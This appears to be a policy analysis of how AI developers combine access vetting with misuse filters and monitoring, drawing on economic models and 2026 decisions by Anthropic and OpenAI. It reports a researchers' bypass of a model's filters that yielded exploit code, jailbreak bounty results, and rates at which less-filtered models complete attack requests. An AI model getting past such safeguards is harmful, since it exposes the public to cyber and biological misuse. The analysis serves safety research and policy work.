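*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example of a numerical limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a threshold *T* to the harm expected each year.

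The developer first pays a red team, a group of people who act as attackers, to try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This shows how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. An "uplift model" then converts the delay into an estimate of risk:

Risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards lower the risk by delaying success until after some people have given up. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk if the assistant did not exist.

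Suppose an attempt succeeds once the assistant has answered 100 harmful requests, which takes 20 days without safeguards. Of 100 attempts a year, 50 last at least 20 days and 10 last at least 60. Two would succeed even without the assistant. If safeguards add 40 days, successes fall from 50 to 10 a year, and the uplift falls from 48 to 8.

If the limit is 5, the safeguards alone are not enough, but adding an access check that keeps out half of the misusers lowers the uplift to 4. If the safeguards then fail completely, the uplift without a check returns to 48, and the check must keep out about 90 per cent of misusers to meet the limit.

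In Clymer and colleagues' plan for such a failure, the developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer allows itself a month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards stop working, because misusers need time to complete an attempt. If an attempt took only days, a month would be too slow, so a developer that relied on access restrictions as a fallback would need to have them in place already.

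In the same safety case, identity checks also complement safeguards, because they make it hard to open a new account after a ban. A separate red team measures how long this takes, and the developer adds the time to the delay. Suppose monitoring would lead to 20 bans during an attempt. If a new account takes 5 minutes, the bans delay the misuser by less than two hours. If it takes 3 days, they delay the misuser by 60 days. The delay from bans is the number of bans multiplied by the time each one adds, so better monitoring adds more delay when identity checks are strong.

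When protection is measured in time, misusers' persistence can also make two barriers complements. Suppose an access check and a filter each add 20 days to an attempt, and all 1,000 misusers are willing to spend up to 30 extra days. Either control alone stops no one, but both together stop everyone because they add 40 days. If misusers instead give up at a steady rate, so that a tenth of them remain after each 20-day delay, 100 succeed against either control alone and 10 against both, as with the original two barriers. Whether the controls are complements therefore depends on whether misusers tend to give up at about the same point or at many different ones. Developers know little about this.

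Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The main alternative is expert judgement, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median forecast for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent a year. The forecast rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, governments required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and AI developers kept their model weights private and added safeguards against misuse. The survey combined private weights and safeguards in one package, so the results don't show how much either contributes without the other.

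### Firewalls and intrusion detection

Computer security has a close precedent for the choice between access restrictions and in-use safeguards. A firewall controls which outsiders can connect to a company's network. An intrusion-detection system monitors what people do on the network and raises alarms for staff to investigate. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) models a firm that chooses how strictly to set each one, knowing that stricter settings also produce more mistakes. The users who get in then decide whether to abuse the system, and the firm decides how often to investigate them.

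Without a detection system, users in this model abuse the network just often enough to make investigating them worthwhile. The rate is *c*/(*φd*), where *c* is the cost of an investigation, *d* is the damage from abuse, and *φ* is the fraction of the damage that an investigation prevents or recovers. In the paper's numerical example, abuse causes damage of 100 and an investigation costs 2 and saves half of that damage, so 4 per cent of users abuse the network. If the firm bore only half of the damage, as an AI developer might, it would have less reason to investigate and the rate would double to 8 per cent.

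A firewall does not change this rate, because outsiders lose nothing when it blocks them and face the same risks as before once they get in. Detection deters people because they face a penalty if staff catch them. In the example, the rate of abuse falls from 4 to 3.2 per cent when the firm sets the system to catch 80 per cent of abuse and investigates every alarm.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu call the two technologies complements if having both is worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone. With the best settings, they can be complements only if the firm would shut out all outsiders without either technology. The table shows the gains from their formulas for the example, in which half of all users are outsiders and 10 per cent of the outsiders are legitimate, and for a variant in which only 5 per cent of the outsiders are legitimate. Gains are in the model's units of payoff per user.

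| | 10% of outsiders legitimate | 5% of outsiders legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with neither technology | Admit outsiders | Shut them out |
| Gain from a firewall alone | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Gain from adding a firewall to detection | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Relation | Substitutes | Complements |

If the firm would admit outsiders anyway, a firewall makes detection less useful because there are fewer people to watch. If the firm would otherwise shut them out, a firewall makes it worthwhile to admit some, and detection becomes more useful because there are more people to watch. Similarly, if an AI developer would otherwise keep a model in-house, vetting might make release possible and so make filters and monitoring more valuable. If it would release the model to everyone anyway, vetting reduces the misuse that those safeguards have to handle.

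The firm also sets the firewall less strictly when it has detection behind it. In the original example, adding detection lowers the share of illegitimate outsiders the firewall blocks from 55 to 49 per cent, and the share of legitimate outsiders it wrongly blocks from 13 to 10 per cent. The firm sets the detection system the same way with or without a firewall. Vigilance lowers avoidance, but avoidance does not affect vigilance, as in the epidemic game with a cost for each contact.

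Even in the variant where the technologies are complements, the firewall is less strict when it is combined with detection, blocking 68 per cent of illegitimate outsiders instead of 75. Detection makes it more worthwhile to have a firewall but less worthwhile to set it strictly. So a regulator who saw an AI company loosen its vetting after improving its monitoring could not conclude that the company now valued vetting less.

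*Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu, 2009) reports that two poorly configured technologies can leave a firm worse off than one alone, even when each would benefit the firm on its own. According to the working paper version, detection may deter enough abuse to make it profitable to admit all outsiders, and a firewall on its default settings then turns away legitimate outsiders for too little benefit. The best settings remove this conflict.

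These results depend on the firm being able to enforce penalties, which is difficult when an anonymous user can open another account. Identity checks could therefore matter even if they excluded nobody, because they would make detection a better deterrent and so reduce how much of it the firm needed. In the example, an abuser gains 8 if undetected and loses 10 if caught. If a verified identity raised the loss to 20, the firm would do best to set the system to catch 40 per cent of abuse instead of 80. False alarms would fall from 64 to 16 per cent of innocent users, and abuse would fall by about half, from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent.

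The model has only one firm, so attackers cannot move to a less protected target. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu cite work by Cremonini and Nizovtsev on attackers who can compare targets before choosing one. In that setting, a security measure does more to protect the firm that adopts it, because attackers concentrate on firms with weaker protection.

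## Published models of developers, users and regulators

A developer that sets its own vetting and filters must also consider the choices of courts, regulators, business partners and customers. Researchers have modelled several of these relationships, but in most of their models each party can choose only one kind of protection. An older model from accident law includes both kinds.

### Liability for doing too much and for taking too little care

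In accident law, avoidance corresponds to a lower activity level, such as driving fewer miles, and vigilance corresponds to care, such as driving more slowly. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how two legal rules affect these choices. Under strict liability, people pay for all the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than due care, the level the court requires. People choose their activity level and care after the rule is fixed.

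Shavell begins with accidents that victims can do nothing to prevent. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care never pay for an accident, so they ignore the danger to pedestrians when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability, they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the expected harm. Strict liability therefore leads to the best level of both care and activity, whereas a negligence rule leads to too much activity.

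By the same reasoning, a negligence rule that covered only filters would give a developer no reason to limit access. Suppose that spending *x* per customer on filtering leaves an expected harm to outsiders of 4/*x*. The sum of the two costs is lowest when *x* is 2. Suppose also that the most valuable customer is worth 12 to the developer before filtering costs, and that the value of the next customer falls by 1 for every thousand customers added.

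| Rule | Filtering per customer | Customers | Total harm (thousands) | Net benefit to society (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2 | 8,000 | 16 | 32 |
| Negligence, due care of 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Negligence, due care of 2.2 | 2.2 | 9,800 | 17.8 | 30.2 |

The last row illustrates another of Shavell's results. If a court cannot control how much of an activity people engage in, it should usually require more care than would otherwise be worth the cost. Here, the extra care is filtering, which makes each customer less dangerous and, because of its cost, discourages the developer from taking on as many customers. A stricter filtering requirement can thus partly substitute for an access rule.

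Shavell suggests that courts leave activity out of due care because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. This reason applies less well to AI, because activity in Shavell's model is only a quantity, while an access restriction also determines who can use the system. A court may be unable to say how many customers a developer should have, but it could decide that the developer should have checked who they were. If courts treated such checks as part of due care, a negligence rule would cover them too.

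When victims can also affect the risk, strict liability can give them too little reason to limit it. Shavell gives the example of a power lawn mower. If the manufacturer pays for every accident in which the owner was careful, the owner has no reason to mow less often. Likewise, if an AI developer always covered a subscriber's losses, the subscriber would have little reason to use the system for fewer risky tasks. Shavell proves that, for accidents between strangers, no liability rule based on the loss and on each side's care can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right level of activity, and they cannot both bear it.

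The model leaves out legal costs and assumes that injurers can pay. A developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims might be unable to prove which model a misuser had used. Courts also generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and a widely used AI system would probably not count as uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against this restriction.

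### How a weak safety standard can lower safety

Many companies build products on another company's AI model, so a regulator has to decide whether to regulate the model's maker, the company building on it, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a "generalist", which makes the underlying model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add, though either company can walk away.

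In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes. The table uses the paper's main example, in which the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and assumes that the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
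|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 makes the product less safe, even though the product exceeds that level without the rule. The generalist knows that if it contributes nothing, the specialist will have to supply all 0.49 to stay in business. The generalist therefore stops spending on safety, and the specialist does only what the rule requires.

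Safety falls by only 0.01 in this case. But with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone also lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some minimum below the unregulated level will lower safety. A minimum above the unregulated level cannot lower safety, but it may leave the specialist with almost no profit.

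With suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. An agreement alone would not achieve this, because once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25. That would raise the specialist's profit to 0.313 and cut the generalist's to 0.125. The standards prevent this, so both companies can profitably contribute more. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation.

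Without a standard, the specialist in this model adds 0.25 regardless of what the generalist does, so their contributions are neither strategic substitutes nor strategic complements. A binding standard makes them substitutes, because each unit the generalist supplies reduces the amount the specialist must add by one unit. For the same reason, a developer that works to a fixed risk limit can substitute filtering for vetting, or vetting for filtering.

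A weak safety standard can backfire in this model only if customers pay more for safer products. If they paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any without a standard, so a weak standard could not reduce it. This matters for misuse because much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety measure the generalist leaves out. In practice, a specialist can add a filter to its own product but cannot vet the generalist's other customers.

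### Users who stop checking

The safer AI systems become, the less users gain by checking them. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, examine whether this tempts developers to become unsafe again. Developers either pay extra to make their AI safe or make it unsafe and risk a penalty. Each user deals with a developer for ten rounds and follows one of five strategies:

- always use the AI and never check;
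- never use it;
- check every round, and stop using the AI after seeing that it is unsafe;
- do the same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds;
- check every round, but after three unsafe rounds stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

Neither side moves first. Over time, users and developers copy the strategies that earn others the most or learn by trial and error.

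In this model, users learn from checking when to stop using the AI. Checking doesn't make any single use safer, so it would be worthless to someone who had to keep using the AI regardless. Checking and the option to avoid the AI are therefore complements for the model's users.

In the main simulations, a user gains 4 from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

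| User | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Checks less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Always checks | 3.5 | −0.58 |
| Never uses AI | 0 | 0 |

When all developers are safe, users who never check do best, however little effort checking takes. But as more users stop checking, unsafe development becomes profitable again. A developer earns 4 from each use, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.1. A safe developer therefore makes 3.5 per round from each user. An unsafe one makes 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 per round from one who checks and leaves after the first round. With these figures, being unsafe is more profitable once more than about 89 per cent of users never check.

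The outcome depends on the cost of checking. If it is low, enough users keep checking and developers continue to act safely. At a cost of 0.5, the simulation cycles as users check less, developers become less safe, users check more and developers improve again. At 1, users check so little that most developers become unsafe, and users then stop using AI altogether. When users and developers learn by trial and error instead of copying others, safe development survives at a cost of 1, because some users keep trying strategies that involve checking, but it disappears at 2.

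A penalty larger than the cost of safety breaks the cycle. If the penalty is 1 instead of 0.1, an unsafe developer makes 3 from a user who never checks, less than the 3.5 it would make by being safe. Users can then stop checking without giving developers a reason to be unsafe. But in the model, the penalty applies whether or not the user checks. If regulators relied on users' complaints to find unsafe products, less checking would mean fewer penalties.

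The model also assumes that each developer stays safe or unsafe for all ten rounds. A developer cannot earn users' trust by being safe and then become unsafe, so even users who would later check less catch an unsafe developer in the first round. Real developers can change a system after people come to rely on it, so the model may understate the danger of users becoming less vigilant.

### Users who reject AI altogether

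Refusing to use AI protects a user from unsafe products, but if everyone refuses, developers have no reason to make safe ones. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, a safe developer pays the extra 0.5 cost of safety even if it has no users, while an unsafe developer with no users pays neither this cost nor a penalty. If unsafe AI harms users, they can therefore keep avoiding it while developers, having no users, don't make it safer. A larger penalty does not remove this outcome.

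*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators and commentators such as journalists. A user either follows a commentator's advice on adopting an AI system or rejects AI whatever the advice. The commentator either pays to investigate the developer or guesses. The developer chooses whether to make safe AI, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. All four choose without seeing what the others have done.

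The table shows the developer's payoffs when the user follows the advice and half of all guesses are wrong.

| Commentator and regulator | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator investigates | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentator guesses, regulator does not enforce | 1.5 | 2 |
| Commentator guesses, regulator enforces | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Either investigation by commentators or enforcement by regulators is enough to make safety the better choice for developers. If regulators do nothing, these payoffs still favour safety as long as more than an eighth of commentators investigate. When commentators do investigate developers, regulators tend to stop enforcing because enforcement is costly, so the two kinds of oversight are substitutes. In another version of the model, commentators investigate regulators instead, and enforcement remains necessary because users learn from the advice only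 whether the regulator is doing its job.

Commentators investigate only if the gain to their reputation exceeds the cost, and they gain nothing from users who ignore them. Users who reject AI regardless of what commentators say therefore weaken commentators' incentive to investigate and developers' incentive to make AI safe. As in the other model, all users can keep rejecting AI if unsafe AI harms them. If even unsafe AI is slightly useful, however, users never benefit from rejecting it.

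Balabanova and colleagues also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles. The models playing regulators mostly chose not to enforce, even in the version where commentators investigated regulators and the theory predicted enforcement.

In this model, users either accept AI or reject it entirely. Real users can give AI fewer tasks or switch to a safer developer. If they could tell which developers were safe, avoiding an unsafe developer would reward a safer one, and users would be less likely to get stuck without any safe AI.

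### Choosing who gets a model first

Unlike these models, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer restrict access, in this case to AI that can find flaws in software. The developer first commits to releasing its AI to everyone, withholding it, or giving it to defenders for a time before the public release. A defender then races to fix each flaw before an attacker exploits it. The defender must find the flaw, write and test a patch, release the patch and wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and build a way to exploit it.

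Releasing the model to attackers and defenders at the same time speeds up both but leaves the attacker with the shorter route. Giving defenders access first works better, and in simulations based on real vulnerability data it is also the best option for the developer after counting the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

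The head start works only if attackers remain a generation behind, so a leak or a rival's release would undermine it. The paper's model also leaves out filters and monitoring. If filters could stop attackers from using a public AI system, defenders would keep some of their advantage after release, and a long head start would probably be worth less.

A rival may also respond to a developer's controls. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, includes a scenario in which two competing developers each choose strict or loose controls. A developer does best if only it loosens its controls, because it wins profitable customers while its rival still blocks many misusers. Being the only strict developer is the worst outcome. Each developer therefore loosens its controls whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed strict.

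The dilemma is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how companies behave. It treats safeguards and identity checks as a single choice. It also ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, so it doesn't show whether a rival's strictness increases or reduces a developer's gain from loosening its own controls. The two developers' controls could therefore be strategic substitutes or complements.

### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

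Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a philosophical argument that safety measures could increase the harm from AI. They compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. The argument has four premises:

1. A serious AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
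2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and want readers to decide which premise to reject. They do not apply the argument to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not lead to more dangerous instruments.

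Whether a safeguard reduces expected damage can depend on whether failure is certain to happen eventually. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year and a failure does damage equal to its power. The yearly chance of failure is 50 per cent without a safeguard and 10 per cent with it. If development continues until something fails, the first failure comes after 2 years on average without the safeguard and after 10 with it, so the safeguard makes the expected damage five times as great. But if researchers find a lasting solution after five years, the expected damage from a first failure is about 1.8 without the safeguard and 1.1 with it. The safeguard reduces expected damage if the dangerous period lasts up to about seven years.

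Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. In one, optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, that they would have to be almost perfect, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

Others propose limiting the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles, and that measures that also delay failure let the danger grow. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. For a climber, handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she slips, so they could be worth having even if she climbs higher.

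The last group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. One is that people might learn enough from that failure to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is harmful on one climb, it is harmful on every climb. Their argument works if each failure sends AI back to a low level of power, as a fall returns the climber to the ground. If development instead continues as before, the total expected damage over the five years is 7.5 without the safeguard and 1.5 with it.

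The third premise describes a form of risk compensation, in which developers build and release more powerful systems because safeguards make those systems seem safe enough. Access restrictions could have the same effect if they made a developer willing to build a model it would otherwise have abandoned. However, a model with fewer users may also do less damage when it fails.

### Which questions the models answer

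None of these models of AI lets a developer choose both access restrictions and in-use safeguards, so they cannot show whether a developer that relies more on one relies less on the other. Shavell's injurers choose both activity and care, but he studies how the law affects each choice, not how one choice affects the other. The firewall model of Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu remains the closest match.

| Question | Models that address it | What they leave out |
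|---|---|---|
| Does a developer that uses one control more use the other less? | None of the AI models | A choice of both controls |
| Does one company's protection affect another's? | Laufer and colleagues, for companies in a supply chain; *GT-HarmBench*, for rivals in an imagined case | Separate choices of access and safeguards |
| How do developers' measures and users' behaviour affect each other? | Bashir and colleagues; Balabanova and colleagues; Landolt and colleagues, for attackers and defenders | Access restrictions in the first two, in-use safeguards in the third |

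Cappelen and colleagues address a different question, which is whether safety measures lead developers to build more dangerous systems.

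## What AI developers have done

AI companies repeatedly chose between access restrictions and in-use safeguards in 2026. Anthropic's decisions are the most informative because it released models of about the same ability under different controls.

### One model with two sets of controls

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to cyber defenders and providers of critical software in April and said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It then moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the next launch. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

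Anthropic deliberately made the filters on Fable 5 too broad because it wanted to release the model quickly, and it accepted that they would catch some harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The filters covered most questions about biology and chemistry, for example, while earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic reported that the new filters took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

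Even a rate of 5 per cent would mean 5 million interruptions in 100 million sessions. If 1 session in 10,000 were malicious and the filters caught every one, only about 1 interruption in 500 would be justified. Anthropic reduced the disruption by sending blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Developers can use stricter filters when false alarms are less disruptive.

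Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day, is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters. At first, only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, could use it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme had about 50 member organisations before June. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. Each vetted group would therefore be exempt only from the filters that obstructed its own work.

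Anthropic still monitored vetted users. The 30-day data retention rule applied to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and to log every time a staff member looked at it. The rule also covered business customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hurt its relations with them.

The change between April and June looks like substitution, with strong filters replacing a tight limit on access. It is better evidence than most because the danger stayed roughly constant. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Fable 5 without its filters would have been about as dangerous as the model the company had held back. But cost may also have played a part, since a company may limit access to a model simply because it is expensive to run. Fable 5 sold for less than half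 the price of Mythos Preview. Even in June, Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans after two weeks because it expected more demand than it could easily serve.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, and again the users with restricted access got looser filters. However, a security team loses much more than an ordinary user when a filter blocks a question about a software flaw. Anthropic might have loosened the filters for such customers because they were less likely to misuse the model, because they needed the answers more, or both.

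### An access ban that ended with a stricter filter

Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also relied on access restrictions as a fallback when safeguards failed, and such a fallback works well only if the developer has built it beforehand.

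*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If companies adopt such controls, a future order could be much narrower.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic argued that no company could make perfect filters and that, if the same standard applied to every leading developer, almost none of their new models could go on sale.

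The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was less reassured. It pointed out that Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous to release publicly, so the public version would pose similar risks if people could easily get past the filters. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much dangerous capability the bypass exposed. Before launch, Anthropic's public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the filters on every kind of request, in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

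Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after its testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single classifier as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. For users who regained access, the classifier also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging.

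In this case, doubt about a filter led to an access restriction, and a better filter led to the restriction's removal. We would expect this if the two were substitutes and the government had some maximum level of risk in mind. The order in which the models returned also fits this explanation. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, four days before it cleared Fable 5 for the public. It evidently accepted careful selection of users in place of the cybersecurity filters.

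The new filter may not have been the only reason the government relented. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for government research. The ban was also costly to American companies that used the models, and its legal and political basis was new. The government did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filter contributed.

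### A pause until the filters improve

By November, Anthropic was again holding models back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, and that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

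The essay also announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this did not affect the models customers could already use. The pause on general release is more useful here because it links a restriction on access directly to the quality of a filter.

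Anthropic increased its work on safeguards while it kept its models off the market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If restricting access were simply a substitute for safeguards, one might have expected Anthropic to spend less on filters during this period.

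The likely explanation is that the restriction was conditional. A filter for public users is worthless to a company that will never release its model, but if the company will release the model as soon as the filter is good enough, all the revenue from release depends on the filter. If the model would earn 100 million dollars a month after general release, a team that gets the filter ready two months sooner is worth 200 million dollars to the company, far more than if the model were already on sale with a mediocre filter. The government's order in June gave Anthropic a similar incentive, and the company produced the new classifier in under three weeks.

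Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways for a government to slow AI development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, and blocking the training or release of new models until the company had built matching safeguards. He was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A fixed limit on access would not provide that reward.

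The timing of the announcement suggests other motives. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after the company raised 81 billion dollars in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. When the essay appeared, the shares rose by about 7 per cent. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay in training. A company under such scrutiny might announce a pause to protect its reputation, but that alone would not explain why Anthropic moved so many of its engineers.

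### Looser filters and closer controls for vetted customers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for cyber defenders, because filters often cannot tell defenders from attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could be a step towards fixing or exploiting them.

In August, OpenAI split the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), members of Daybreak Blue can use the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen requests about cybersecurity, and members of Daybreak Red can also use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

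OpenAI tested the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits. The figures are the share of these requests that each version completed.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

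Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because the model's trained refusals stopped nearly all the same requests. This kind of overlap makes two barriers substitutes. Blue members benefit on more ordinary defensive work, which the filters sometimes block but the model does not refuse.

Comparing the first and last rows gives a rough idea of how effective the vetting has to be. If misusers make the same kinds of requests as those in the test, one with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber would get about 63 times as many answers as one with the public model. Vetting would then have to keep out about 98 per cent of misusers for the specialised model to give them no more help in total than the public one would. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the share its vetting keeps out.

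OpenAI loosens its filters for vetted users but supervises them more closely. Members of both tiers have to verify their identity, accept limits on what they use the models for and make legal declarations, and OpenAI monitors their use. From September, individual members also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, which make it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account. OpenAI encouraged members to let another automated system review risky actions before its coding agent carried them out.

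OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian version of the application page with its contract terms in English, requires business customers to restrict access to named accounts and approved purposes. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. If someone uses a customer's accounts in breach of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. OpenAI can only enforce these penalties if it knows who the customer is and finds out about the misuse, so identity checks and monitoring are complements here. The penalties also shift some of the risk from OpenAI to the customer, which can do more to prevent misuse by its own staff.

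Users must pass stricter vetting to get the same freedom with newer models. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed the following arrangements on the programme's help page.

| Models | Unvetted users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
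| GPT‑6.2 Sol, GPT‑6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals cannot normally get Red access. So as its models became more capable, OpenAI tightened the vetting required for looser filters and kept more people on the standard filters. This does not show how the two controls affect each other, because the danger grew at the same time. The difference between tiers for a single model is more informative.

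Daybreak members, too, are still monitored after vetting. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, under which a provider processes their data and discards it immediately. OpenAI does not grant this to Daybreak members by default. Organisations that combine it with GPT‑6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing. This system lets OpenAI look for risky activity without storing the data in the usual way (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

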